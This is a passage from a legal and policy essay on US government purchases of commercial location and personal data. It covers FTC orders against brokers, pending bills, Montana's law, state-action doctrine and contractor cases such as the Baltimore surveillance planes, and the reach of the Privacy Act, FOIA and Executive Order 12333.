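The framework requires a public report every two years. According to the Intelligence Community website, the first was declassified on September 15, 2026. It is short, but Sherman writes that it includes new statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, and some information on what they spend and how they use the data. That is an improvement on 2022, when the director's advisers found that the agencies did not know how much they were collecting.

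Federal law enforcement agencies publish no equivalent, and Sherman argues that the intelligence report has widened the gap between them and the intelligence agencies. Some departments have offices in both groups. The framework covers Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the intelligence arm of the Coast Guard, but not ICE or the Secret Service. It covers the intelligence side of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, but not their criminal investigators. When an intelligence office buys data partly for its department's other work, it must follow the framework only "to the maximum extent practicable".

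The agencies that can use purchased data to arrest or deport people disclose less about that data than intelligence agencies do. Most of what the public knows about ICE's purchases comes from lawsuits, leaks and one audit.

### Orders against the brokers

The FTC has used its power over unfair or deceptive business practices against companies that sell data. In January 2024 it announced an order against the broker X-Mode, now called Outlogic. The agency alleged, among other things, that X-Mode had not told users that it sold their data to government contractors for national security purposes. The order bars the company from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. It also requires procedures to stop customers from connecting the data to political demonstrations, which on its face would cover the protest list.

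In December 2024 the FTC announced an order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, the brokers that supplied much of Homeland Security's location data. The order bars them from selling or using sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. Venntel's customers are mainly government agencies, so the exception matters more for Venntel than for most brokers. The X-Mode order has a narrower exception, for data collected abroad and used by federal agencies for national security.

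The orders also leave much of the market untouched. They do not stop these brokers from selling data about ordinary places, such as the street outside someone's home, if the brokers meet the orders' other conditions. Each order binds only the companies it names, so an agency whose supplier is under an order can buy from another supplier.

### What the bills would forbid

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would instead restrict the buyer, by barring police and intelligence agencies from obtaining certain records from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". Those records include location data, the contents of messages, customer records that phone and internet companies may not give the government directly, and material scraped illegitimately from websites. The House passed the bill in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up.

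The ban would apply whether the seller collected the data itself or bought it from another company. An agency that does neither police nor intelligence work could still buy the data, but could not pass it on to one that does. The ban would also cover state and local police, so a federal agency could not have a sheriff buy the data for it.

The exceptions are fairly narrow. The bill protects people in the United States and Americans abroad, so agencies could still buy data about foreigners overseas. It doesn't cover public social media posts or public government records. Agencies could still get the protected records with a warrant, court order or subpoena, whichever the law requires for that kind of record. If an agency broke the rule, courts could not admit the records, or evidence derived from them, at trial. That would help a defendant who found out about the purchase, but it would do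 little for someone on the protest list who was never charged.

The bill would clearly forbid the agency to buy the broker's files, but it is less clear whether it would forbid buying the finished protest list. The vendor could argue that a name with a probability beside it is the vendor's own opinion, not location data. The agency could reply that it had bought nothing else of value. A court would have to decide how much a vendor can transform the data before the ban stops applying.

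Two more recent bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Security and Freedom Enhancement Act, would forbid police and intelligence agencies to buy a wider range of sensitive information, according to the Brennan Center, but would still let them obtain it with a warrant, court order or subpoena. *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), lists both among the current proposals, along with the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act.

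An intelligence bill reported to the full U.S. House would require defense intelligence agencies to avoid duplicate purchases of commercial data. This would save money without restricting what the agencies can learn.

### Montana's law

In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases when it enacted a law known as SB 282. State and local government there may not pay for several kinds of data that would otherwise require legal process, including electronic communications, information from tracking devices, records of electronic payments, and sensitive data on matters such as health, religion and personal associations. The law also covers pseudonymous data, which carries a code instead of a name, and so rules out an argument like the one ICE makes about advertising IDs.

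Montana's police can still get the information with a warrant, the device owner's consent, or a court-approved investigative subpoena. A state legislature cannot regulate federal purchasing, so ICE can buy a Montanan's location history even though the county sheriff cannot. In January 2026, Venkatesh and Yu wrote that other states were "poised to follow".

### What agencies say they would lose

When ICE refused to stop using location data after the 2023 audit, it argued that the data fills gaps in investigations and produces leads that might otherwise stay hidden. In the case of the tunnel under the restaurant in San Luis, for example, investigators had no suspect and no known crime, only data showing phones crossing the border where there was no official crossing. They could not have shown a judge probable cause before looking at the data, because their probable cause came from it.

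The Brennan Center replies that its opponents have offered no evidence that legal process harms public safety, and that until recently police needed it to get this kind of information. That is a good answer for cases that begin with a suspect or a crime, where police can apply for a warrant, but not really for the San Luis case. A warrant rule would end most open-ended searching through bought data, and the bills' supporters would do better to defend that result than to suggest that little would change. They can reasonably defend it because the same kind of searching produces the protest list.

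The 2022 panel said that losing access to certain datasets would put intelligence agencies at a "significant disadvantage" to foreign adversaries, CBS News reported. The Biden administration made a similar argument when it opposed the House bill in 2024, adding that a ban would not protect Americans' privacy if foreign governments and private companies could still buy the data.

The Brennan Center answers that the Justice Department now restricts exports of sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, and that only the American government can arrest or deport people in the United States. The second point is stronger, because a foreign service can get around the export restrictions by buying through a front company but still cannot prosecute people in the United States. Experts at interface, a European technology policy group, draw the opposite conclusion from the agencies.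 They argue that the trade is itself a security risk because foreign adversaries can also get the data that European agencies buy. On that view, a government should want less of this data on sale, yet its own agencies help fund the trade.

Both sides argue mostly from examples. Accounts of a few unsuccessful searches and counts of how often bought data led to an arrest would be more informative than the San Luis example, but law enforcement agencies have no general duty to publish either.

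### Section 702 and the stalled bills

Supporters of a purchase ban have tried to attach it to a law the government badly wants to keep. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners overseas without individual warrants, including their messages with people in the United States. The FBI can search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. Congress has to renew the authority periodically, and POGO called for the next renewal to include a ban on data purchases.

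In 2026, Republicans in the House Freedom Caucus and many Democrats refused to extend Section 702 without reforms, above all a warrant requirement for searches involving Americans. An article on Techdirt's *section 702* page describes the dispute a few days before the June 12 deadline and reports that Pulte's appointment had alarmed even lawmakers who usually support the intelligence agencies. Congress did not renew the authority in time, and it lapsed that month.

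The lapse of Section 702 did not restrict data purchases, because agencies do not need that authority to buy from a company. It may have made purchases more useful, as a substitute for some of what the program supplied. Just Security reported that the Government Surveillance Reform Act was still pending in July.

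## When a private company counts as the government

The rules on data purchases mostly restrict the agency that buys the data, not the company that collected it. But the Constitution can restrict the company too if a court treats its conduct as state action, meaning the government's own conduct. Constitutional limits then apply from the moment the company starts collecting, and the agency cannot defend itself by saying it only bought the results. Courts rarely treat an ordinary supplier's conduct as state action. They are more willing to do so when the company carries out a duty that the state owes to somebody, or acts at the state's direction.

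### A school, a nursing home and a prison doctor

Most of the leading cases are suits under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights "under color of" state law. The Supreme Court gives that phrase the same meaning as "state action", so a plaintiff suing a private person must show that the state was responsible for what that person did.

In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court heard a case about a private school in Brookline, Massachusetts, for about fifty teenagers with drug, alcohol or behavioral problems. Public bodies had referred nearly all of them, and nobody paid tuition. Public money made up at least 90 percent of the school's budget, and 99 percent in one year. The director fired a counselor who had supported students' demands for a larger role in running the school, and later fired five teachers the day after they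 announced that they were forming a union. All six sued, arguing that the school had punished them for their speech.

The Court held, seven to two, that the school was not a state actor, so the First Amendment did not restrict it. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared it to companies that build roads or submarines for the government, which do not become the government even if they have no other customers. The state regulated the school in detail, but no regulation had influenced the firings. The fired staff also argued that the school performed a public function. Burger agreed, but he said the function had to be one that was "traditionally the exclusive prerogative of the State", and Massachusetts had only recently begun to provide for such students.

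On the same day, the Court decided *Blum v. Yaretsky*, about New York nursing homes that moved patients to cheaper care without a hearing. The state paid the medical bills of more than 90 percent of the patients and made doctors fill in a form that scored each patient's condition. The Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was legally the state's own. Approving or tolerating the decision is not enough. Because the doctors could depart from the score, the Court regarded the decisions as theirs. A company that mechanically applied a scoring rule written by the state would have a much weaker defense. Justice Byron White, concurring in both cases, looked for such a rule, a "rule of decision" for which the state was responsible.

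Six years later, a private doctor did count as the state. Quincy West, a prisoner in North Carolina, had torn his Achilles tendon. Samuel Atkins, whom the state paid about $52,000 a year to run two clinics a week at its prison hospital, put the leg in a series of casts. West alleged that Atkins admitted he needed surgery but refused to schedule it. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Atkins was a state actor when he treated prisoners, even though he worked part-time under a contract. The Court based its decision on his function within the prison system. The Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, obliges a state to provide medical care to the people it locks up. North Carolina had passed that duty to Atkins and forbidden West to see any other doctor. The Court wrote that contracting out the care "does not relieve the State of its constitutional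 duty".

The school and prison hospital cases differ largely in who was suing. West sued over medical care that North Carolina owed him, whereas the school's staff sued, and Massachusetts owed the education to the students. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in the school case, objected that a state should not escape the Constitution by delegating its statutory duty. He added that the majority would apparently accept that the school's treatment of its students could be state action. *State Action and Student Rights*, an essay in the *Yale Law and Policy Review*, argues for that result, at least for students with disabilities whom public authorities place in private schools. *West* supports the essay's position because those students also depend on a contractor for something the state must provide.

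In 2019, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private nonprofit that New York City had designated to run the public access channels on a Manhattan cable system. The nonprofit had barred two people from putting programs on the channels. The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the opinion, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that a private body can become a state actor when, for example, it performs a traditional and exclusive public function, the government compels it to take a particular action, or the government acts jointly with it. The Court has kept the public-function test narrow, and very few activities, such as running elections or a company town, have met it.

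Surveillance does not obviously meet that test, because private detectives, insurers and journalists also investigate people. *West* does not fit surveillance neatly either, because the state must provide medical care to prisoners, but its duty to protesters is to leave them alone unless it has good grounds not to. Someone tracked by a contractor will therefore usually have a stronger case if they argue that the government directed or took part in the tracking. Courts have dealt with that argument in cases about evidence for more than a century.

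### The silver platter

In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using evidence that federal officers had seized unconstitutionally. The Fourth Amendment did not yet apply to the states, so the bar did not cover evidence from local police, who could search a house illegally and give what they found to federal agents for use in federal trials.

The practice got its name from *Lustig v. United States* (1949). A Secret Service agent told police in Camden, New Jersey, about suspicious guests at a hotel. The police searched the room and then called the agent in to examine what they had found. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a search is federal if a federal official "had a hand in it", but not if local police hand over the evidence "on a silver platter". He concluded that the agent had taken part, even though the police had started the search without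 him, because the agent helped select the evidence before the search ended. The Supreme Court overturned Lustig's conviction.

This rule gave federal agents a reason to stay out of state searches, and it lasted only eleven more years. An encyclopedia article, *Elkins v. United States*, identifies two changes that undermined it. In 1949 the Supreme Court applied the ban on unreasonable searches to the states, so federal courts were now accepting evidence that local police had obtained unconstitutionally. About half the states had also begun to exclude such evidence from their own trials, and the federal courts were frustrating those states' policies by admitting it. The Court abolished the rule in *Elkins v. United States* (1960). Since then, federal prosecutors have been unable to use evidence from a state search that would have been unconstitutional if federal officers had carried it out,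 even if no federal officer took part.

A purchase from a data broker resembles the old practice, because the agency receives something it could not have collected in the same way itself. But *Elkins* does not apply, because the Fourth Amendment, which by 1960 bound the local police who were supplying the evidence, does not bind a private company acting on its own. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had taken papers from a man's office and passed them to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let the government keep the papers because no official had taken part in the theft. *Elkins* left that decision in place, so private suppliers can still give the government such evidence as long as they really are acting privately.

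### Repeating a private search, and encouraging one

*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) is the parcel case Sobel relies on to defend data purchases. Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, cut into a tube inside it and found plastic bags of white powder. They put the bags back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the agent did not need a warrant to reopen the package, because he could expect to learn nothing that the employees had not already told him. The chemical test went further than the employees had, but the Court allowed it because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that fact.

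Officials may therefore repeat a private search but may not go beyond it without a warrant. In *Walter v. United States*, decided four years earlier, a company had received boxes of film by mistake. Its employees read the labels, which suggested that the films were obscene, but did not watch them. FBI agents then ran the films through a projector, and the Court held that this was a further search requiring a warrant.

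All of this assumes that the company acted for itself, which was the disputed point in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal regulations allowed, but did not require, railroads to test workers' breath and urine after certain accidents and rule violations. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that these tests were private. The regulations overrode state laws and union agreements that stood in the way of testing, forbade railroads to bargain away their power to test, and gave the government access to some of the results. A worker who refused a test had to come off the job. The Court found that the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in the testing, so the Fourth Amendment applied even though no official had ordered the tests. The railroad workers still lost, because the Court found the tests reasonable without a warrant. Similarly,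 treating a surveillance contractor as the government does not by itself make the surveillance illegal.

When an individual carries out the search, lower courts usually ask whether officials knew about it and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help them or had his own reasons. Payment can count heavily. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee whom the Drug Enforcement Administration had paid for earlier tips opened a case, hoping for another reward. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated him as the government's agent. A vendor that searches only because an agency pays it is in much the same position.

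### Files that only a computer had examined

*Jacobsen* is harder to apply when software has done the private search. Many internet companies scan users' files for known images of child sexual abuse. They compute a short code, called a hash, from each file's contents and compare it with the hashes of images that someone has already reviewed. Identical files produce identical hashes. Federal law doesn't require companies to look for abuse images, but they must report any they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police.

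When a police officer opens a file that no company employee has viewed, judges disagree about whether he is repeating the company's search or going beyond it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020, unrelated to the 1976 bank records case), the Sixth Circuit held that a detective could open two files that Google's software had matched. The court compared the match to the Federal Express employees' inspection of the package. It reasoned that the match made it virtually certain what the files showed, so opening them told the detective little new.

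The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). No one at Google had looked at Wilson's attachments, and Google's report gave only a general category for each image. The officer learned what the images showed by opening them. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also held that a hash match did not allow police to open the file without a warrant. But it let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

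*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows that a nominally private intermediary can conduct a government search. AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the National Center, a nonprofit, opened the email and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that the National Center was either a government entity or the government's agent, because federal statutes gave it law enforcement duties and powers that private citizens do not have. He also held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search, since AOL had matched only one image and had never opened the email.

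None of the four courts treated the internet company as an arm of the government. The companies had their own reasons to keep such images off their services, and they were required to report the images but not to search for them. Even the reasoning most favorable to the police depends on the near certainty of a hash match, and a list of names with a probability for each, like the invented protest list, is far less certain.

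### The planes over Baltimore

The fullest American decision on contractor surveillance concerns a Baltimore program in which a company did almost all of the watching. Persistent Surveillance Systems, based in Ohio, flew camera planes over the city for several months in 2016 before the public learned of the flights from news reports. The city ended them after an outcry. In December 2019 the police commissioner announced a new program with the same company, and in April 2020 the city's spending board approved a contract for a six-month trial. The first funding request was for $3,690,667. The money came from Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropic organization, not the city budget.

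The company flew three planes for roughly twelve hours a day when the weather allowed, covering about 90 percent of the city. Their cameras took one picture a second, each showing around 32 square miles. A person appeared as a single pixel. The contract set that resolution and limited the flights to daylight, although the technology could have done more.

Between 15 and 25 company analysts worked in two shifts, seven days a week. When they learned of a murder, nonfatal shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, they tracked the dots that had been near the scene backward and forward in time. According to the trial court's opinion in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2020), an analyst needed about an hour to trace two hours of one vehicle's movements. The company aimed to send a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. The full report could cover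 where people from the scene had gone, whom they had met and where those people had gone afterward. The contract also let the company connect its software to the police department's street cameras, gunshot detectors and license plate readers, which could help identify the person or vehicle behind a dot. The pictures stayed on the company's servers, officially for 45 days.

A group of community activists sued the police and the commissioner, but not the company. One plaintiff, Erricka Bridgeford, regularly went to the scenes of shootings soon after they happened, so the cameras were especially likely to record her. The police suggested that the contractor's acts were not theirs. Judge Richard Bennett rejected this because the company was acting under a contract that the city had approved, and because the city's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that the company would be exercising powers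 that traditionally belonged only to the police. But he refused to stop the flights because he thought the footage, which showed people as anonymous dots and had gaps every night, revealed too little to count as a search.

In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), eight of the fifteen judges on the full Fourth Circuit held that accessing the program's data was a search and that operating the program without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. By then the trial run had ended, a new mayor opposed the program, and the police and the company had deleted about 86 percent of the pictures. The same eight judges held that the case was still live because the police kept the remaining images and about 200 investigation briefings. Chief Judge Roger Gregory, relying on *Carpenter*, reasoned that most people start and end the day at home, so analysts could often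 pick up the same person the next morning, and that a few known points are usually enough to identify someone. He compared the program to attaching an ankle monitor to everyone in the city.

The Fourth Circuit addressed the contractor's role in only one footnote, where it noted Bennett's finding that the company was a state actor, "making its actions attributable to Defendants". After that, it described the flights as the government's. The city had argued that the case was about as far from *Carpenter* as a case could be. Gregory agreed that the cases differed in an important way, but he thought the difference weakened the city's position. In *Carpenter*, phone companies had collected the records from their own subscribers and the police only asked for some of them, while in Baltimore, he wrote, "the government does both".

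The city could not avoid responsibility by using a private company, because the company had no purpose of its own in photographing Baltimore. It flew where and when the contract required and produced its reports for the police. Private funding did not change the result. This fits *Rendell-Baker*, where public funding did not make a private decision public. By the same reasoning, private funding should not make a police program private.

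The decision is a weaker precedent on contractors than it looks, though. Bennett's finding rested partly on a concession that another city's lawyers would probably not repeat, and nobody disputed the point on appeal. A police department that did dispute it could argue that private companies have long taken aerial photographs, but it would still have trouble explaining why a contract to track people for the police was not joint action with the police.

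The case also shows that a contractual limit may do little to restrain a contractor. The city had told the courts that the company would keep pictures for 45 days. Auditors from New York University's Policing Project found that the company had kept everything from the first three months indefinitely, and that it later kept a whole day's pictures whenever a police request for that day had turned up relevant images.

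### From a broker to a hired search

The cases fall on a rough scale based on how much of the collecting and searching the company did for the government. At one end are companies that gather data for their own business, as Google did in *Chatrie* and the phone companies did in *Carpenter*. In both cases, the Supreme Court treated the government's acquisition of the data as the search and did not suggest that the companies' earlier collection was state action. A broker that buys coordinates from weather apps is at the same end, so Fourth Amendment protection depends largely on whether the government's purchase of that data can itself be a search.

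Selling only to the government does not necessarily bring a broker closer to being treated as part of it. Under *Rendell-Baker*, a company can depend entirely on public contracts and remain private. An agency would have to do more, such as tell the broker which data to collect or promise to buy whatever it gathered in a particular neighborhood. A company that photographs license plates for its own database and lets police search it is harder to classify. It collects on its own initiative, but if police departments choose where its cameras go, it resembles the Baltimore contractor more closely.

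Baltimore falls in the middle because the company worked under a standing contract and recorded everyone, but focused on particular people only after a crime. A court that follows the Fourth Circuit would attribute both the recording and the analysis to the police.

A private company most clearly counts as the government when an agency asks it to look for a named person. When Securus located particular phones for the Missouri sheriff's department, it acted much like a hotel clerk who opens a guest's suitcase because an officer asked. Under *Skinner* and *Walther*, a court should readily treat Securus's conduct as a government search if the target had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

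A single order can involve both private and government action. The vendor in the protest example gathered its location data and social media posts before the agency called, so that collection was probably private. It then searched the data for the marchers because the agency asked it to, and that search looks much more like the government's own act.

Gray (2024), in *Is Google a State Agent?*, argues for a broader view of when a company acts as the state under the Fourth Amendment, and argues that existing precedents support it. His approach would apply constitutional limits closer to the point where data is first collected, which is where most of the tracking happens. It would also have courts supervise much ordinary commercial record-keeping, including records that no official has ever requested. *Chatrie* makes this change less necessary because it protects the user when the government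 compels a company to hand over records, without treating the company as the government.

### Treating AI vendors as state actors

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed a different expansion in *AI Systems as State Actors* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2019). They were concerned less with searches than with software that helps governments decide who receives benefits, keeps a job or goes to jail. When people challenged such decisions, agencies often said they could not explain the software because a vendor had built it, while vendors treated its workings as trade secrets. Crawford and Schultz argued that courts should treat developers as state actors when their AI systems directly influence government decisions. They drew on the same three routes Kavanaugh listed: public function, compulsion and joint action.

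One example comes from Houston, where the school district rated teachers with a private company's statistical model. The company kept the method secret, so teachers at risk of losing their jobs could not check their scores. Under the proposal, a teacher could bring a constitutional claim against the company that designed the model as well as against the district. The company is better placed than the district to find and correct errors, and it may have sold the same model to many other districts.

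The main difficulty is *Blum*, which requires the state to be responsible for the specific conduct at issue. A developer usually chooses its data and method before any agency becomes a customer. The agency then decides whether to buy the system, what to use it for and how much weight to give its output. People can already challenge those government decisions without a new legal theory. The Houston teachers sued only their school district, and in 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go toward trial because they had no way to verify their scores. Courts could go further and forbid agencies to rely on a score the agency cannot explain. Vendors would then have to disclose more or lose the sale, and courts would not need to decide whether the vendors were part of the state.

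*Halleck*, decided the same year, is another obstacle, because calculating a score is not something that only governments have traditionally done. Kavanaugh also defended the state action doctrine as a protection for private freedom. A developer that became a state actor might face First Amendment claims over which customers it refused or what its system would not produce, at least in its government work. It is also unclear how much a developer's product would have to influence a government decision to make the developer a state actor. Spreadsheets influence government decisions too, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an agency is using it.

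The proposal is much stronger for a vendor that runs a system day to day for an agency and applies the agency's criteria to real people. That company resembles Atkins in his prison clinic, and courts could reach it under *West* if the state owed those people the service, or under the rules on joint action if it did not. *The Blueprint for a Civil Rights Lawsuit against Government Surveillance Contractors* (2026) relies on similar precedents to argue that Section 1983 suits could reach Clearview AI, the face recognition company, and Palantir, which combines data from many sources into profiles. The argument fits some of these companies' activities better than others. Clearview acted much like a broker when it collected billions of photographs from the internet on its own initiative, so the argument is weaker for its database than it would be for a search that Clearview ran for a detective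 looking for one suspect.

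## Statutes that follow the work, and work that may not be handed over

Congress can bind a contractor even if no court has found the contractor to be a state actor. It usually does so with an on-behalf-of clause, which extends a law to work done for an agency, and several federal information laws contain one. These clauses work reasonably well when a company runs an agency's own files, but poorly when it lets the agency search files it also keeps for other customers.

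### The Privacy Act and its contractor clause

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs personal records across the federal government, but most of its duties apply only to a "system of records". Under the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidelines, *Privacy Act Implementation* (1975), a group of files qualifies only if it consists of records about individuals, an agency controls it, and the agency retrieves information from it by name or another personal identifier, such as a number or fingerprint. Only citizens and permanent residents count as individuals, so the Act does not protect a file that concerns only foreign visitors.

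The agency must actually look people up this way. OMB gave the example of an agency that keeps files on the firms it regulates. The files contain personal information about company officers, but they are not a system of records if staff search them only by firm. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., likewise held that the ability to search by name is not enough. The rule made more sense when records were kept in filing cabinets. Software can now search almost any file for a name, so whether the Act covers a file depends largely on how an agency's employees usually search it.

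An agency with a system of records must publish a notice describing it, keep the records accurate and protect them. It must also give the public 30 days to comment before putting the system to a new use, according to the *Privacy Act Overview* (2025) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. People can generally ask to see their records and have errors corrected.

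Subsection (m) extends these duties to contractors. When an agency contracts for a system of records to be run "by or on behalf of the agency" to carry out one of its functions, the agency must make the Act's requirements apply to that system as far as its authority allows. The contractor's employees can face the Act's criminal penalties for unlawful disclosure.

OMB wrote that the clause covers systems that take the place of one the agency would otherwise have run itself. It covers the medical records kept by a company that provides health care to an agency's staff, but not a defense manufacturer's personnel files, because the manufacturer would keep those anyway. The clause applies even if the contract does not mention a system of records, as long as the company cannot do the work without one.

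In 1976 the general counsel of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare advised that the Privacy Act did not apply if a contractor built a system of records to do its research but gave the department only statistics or reports. OMB's lawyers rejected this in a 1979 opinion, which agencies received with *Application of Subsection (m) of the Privacy Act* (Haase and Nichols, 1980). They reasoned that the department would have collected the same data if its own staff had done the work, so the contractor was performing an agency function. An agency therefore cannot avoid the Privacy Act just by leaving the records with the contractor and receiving only the results.

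*Privacy Act of 1974 Has Little Impact on Federal Contractors* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that agencies and contractors did not clearly understand the clause, gave it low priority and trained few people to apply it. Federal acquisition rules now require standard privacy terms in any contract that involves designing, developing or operating a system of records for an agency function. But courts have read the clause fairly narrowly. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) describes a 1996 case in which a federal court in Virginia refused to apply it to a community organization because the organization was not in the business of keeping records for federal agencies. Most courts also hold that an injured person can sue only the agency under the Act, even when the contractor broke the rules.

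### Searching someone else's database

A data broker's database usually fails the test of agency control. The broker built it before the agency became a customer, sells access to others and would keep it if the agency left. OMB's 1975 guidelines state that subsection (m) was not meant to cover private companies' own record systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, reached the same conclusion in *Privacy's Gap* (2003). At the time, officials were defending plans to search commercial databases for signs of terrorism and promising to obey the privacy laws.

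The Act does apply when an analyst copies a broker's entry on someone into a case file that staff retrieve by name, because the copy becomes part of a system of records. The Act still does not cover the rest of the broker's database, including entries the analyst read but did not copy.

The E-Government Act of 2002, which requires the privacy impact assessments that Homeland Security failed to complete, makes a similar distinction. *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003) requires an agency to carry out an assessment when it systematically adds purchased personal data to its own systems, but not when it is "merely querying" a commercial source now and then with technology it already has. The agency still needs an assessment before it buys a new system that collects personal data. National security systems are exempt altogether. Government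 Executive (2024) reported in January that the exception for queries was still in force and that OMB was asking the public how to update its guidance.

The line made some sense when a query meant one clerk looking up one address. By 2005 agencies were already using queries for much more. GAO's *Personal Information* (2006) found that four departments and agencies had arranged about $30 million of contracts with data resellers in a single year, and that 91 percent of the use, by value, was for law enforcement or counterterrorism. One FBI program gave all the bureau's offices online access to commercial databases, where staff could find a person's aliases, relatives, vehicles and assets.

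The resellers did not offer the protections that the Privacy Act requires of agencies. They generally passed on data as they had received it, without guaranteeing that it was accurate for any particular purpose. Someone who found an error usually had to ask the original source to correct it, since most resellers corrected only mistakes they had introduced themselves. GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies to say explicitly in their privacy notices when they used resellers. OMB officials agreed that proper use mattered, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

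Some arrangements fall between a company running an agency's files and selling access to its own. Suppose a broker agrees to load an agency's list of names into its system and send an alert whenever someone on the list moves. The address data belongs to the broker, but the watchlist and alerts exist only because of the contract, and the agency would otherwise have to keep them itself. Under the reasoning in OMB's 1979 opinion, subsection (m) should cover at least the watchlist and alerts. An agency could reply that it had bought a standard commercial feature, and it is unclear from the statute who would be right.

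### Records of protest and belief

The Privacy Act also limits what agencies' records may contain, and this limit applies to purchases better than most of the Act's other rules do. Subsection (e)(7), in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, forbids an agency to maintain a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" unless a statute or that person expressly authorizes it, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity.

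"Maintain" includes "collect" and "use", so the limit covers an agency that buys a record of someone's political activity just as if its own officers had written it. The limit still applies if the agency files the record under a date or place instead of a name, because the appeals court in Washington held in *Albright v. United States* (1980) that subsection (e)(7) applies even to records outside a system of records. Police and intelligence agencies can exempt their systems from many of the Act's duties, but not from subsection (e)(7).

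The law enforcement exception removes much of this protection. In *MacPherson v. IRS* (1986), the Ninth Circuit let the tax agency keep notes on speeches at tax protesters' conventions, although the agency was not investigating the speaker for a particular crime. The same court was stricter in *Garris v. FBI* (2019), ordering the FBI to delete a memo about the website Antiwar.com because the bureau had not shown that keeping it still served an authorized law enforcement activity. An agency that buys a list of marchers would therefore have to justify both getting it and keeping it.

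The limit does not cover the vendor's own files, because the Act applies only to agencies and the systems run for them. A company may record who attends rallies for as long as it likes. If an official reads such a record on the company's screen and saves nothing, the agency can argue that it never maintained the record. Critics could respond that looking up the record is a "use", but the record must first belong to the agency in some sense, and under OMB's guidelines that depends on whether the agency controls it.

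### Public records and information security

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments, which private researchers had kept. The government had relied on the study's results and had a right to obtain the data, but it had never used that right, and the Court ruled that the right alone did not make the data agency records.

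In 2007, Congress expanded the definition of a record to include information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". An agency therefore cannot put its files beyond public reach by paying a company to store them. But the quoted phrase limits the amendment considerably. Neither a broker's location database nor the working files an analyst builds while preparing a report are kept to manage an agency's records. The Privacy Act has a broader test, which is whether the contractor is performing an agency function, so the same files could fall under that act but outside the 2007 definition.

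Even when the agency holds a record, it may withhold a company's trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by removing the requirement to show that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies as confidential at least when the company keeps it private in practice and the government has promised to do the same. A requester may get the contract and the total price but not the vendor's sources, method or error rates, which are most useful for judging the surveillance.

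Of these statutes, federal information-security law has the broadest clause covering work done on an agency's behalf. It makes agencies responsible for protecting information that anyone collects or maintains for them, and according to the GAO report on resellers, agencies' security programs must extend to contractors. However, the law mainly protects against unauthorized access. It does little to stop an authorized employee from using a secure system to look up someone he has no good reason to investigate.

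### Asking someone else to do it

The White House's *Executive Order 12333 United States Intelligence Activities*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents have amended, sets the basic limits on what intelligence agencies may collect. Section 2.12, headed "Indirect Participation", forbids the agencies to take part in activities that the order prohibits or to "request any person to undertake" them.

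This wording covers companies as well as other governments, whether or not the agency pays. But it applies only if the agency requested the activity and the order itself forbids it. An ordinary purchase from a broker probably meets neither condition. The agency is requesting only a copy of data that the broker has already collected. The order also lets agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the Attorney General approves, and the Defense Department's procedures treat information that the public can buy as publicly available. Another section of the order expressly permits contracts with private companies for authorized intelligence purposes.

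The argument for the agency gets weaker as its purchase order becomes more specific. The executive order generally forbids the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States. If the CIA paid a company to intercept an American's calls in Chicago, it would be requesting a forbidden activity, regardless of the contract's wording. A standing purchase order for next month's location data from one neighborhood is harder to classify. The agency has requested little if the company would have gathered the data anyway, but if the company adds new apps or sensors to fill the order, it is collecting because the agency asked.

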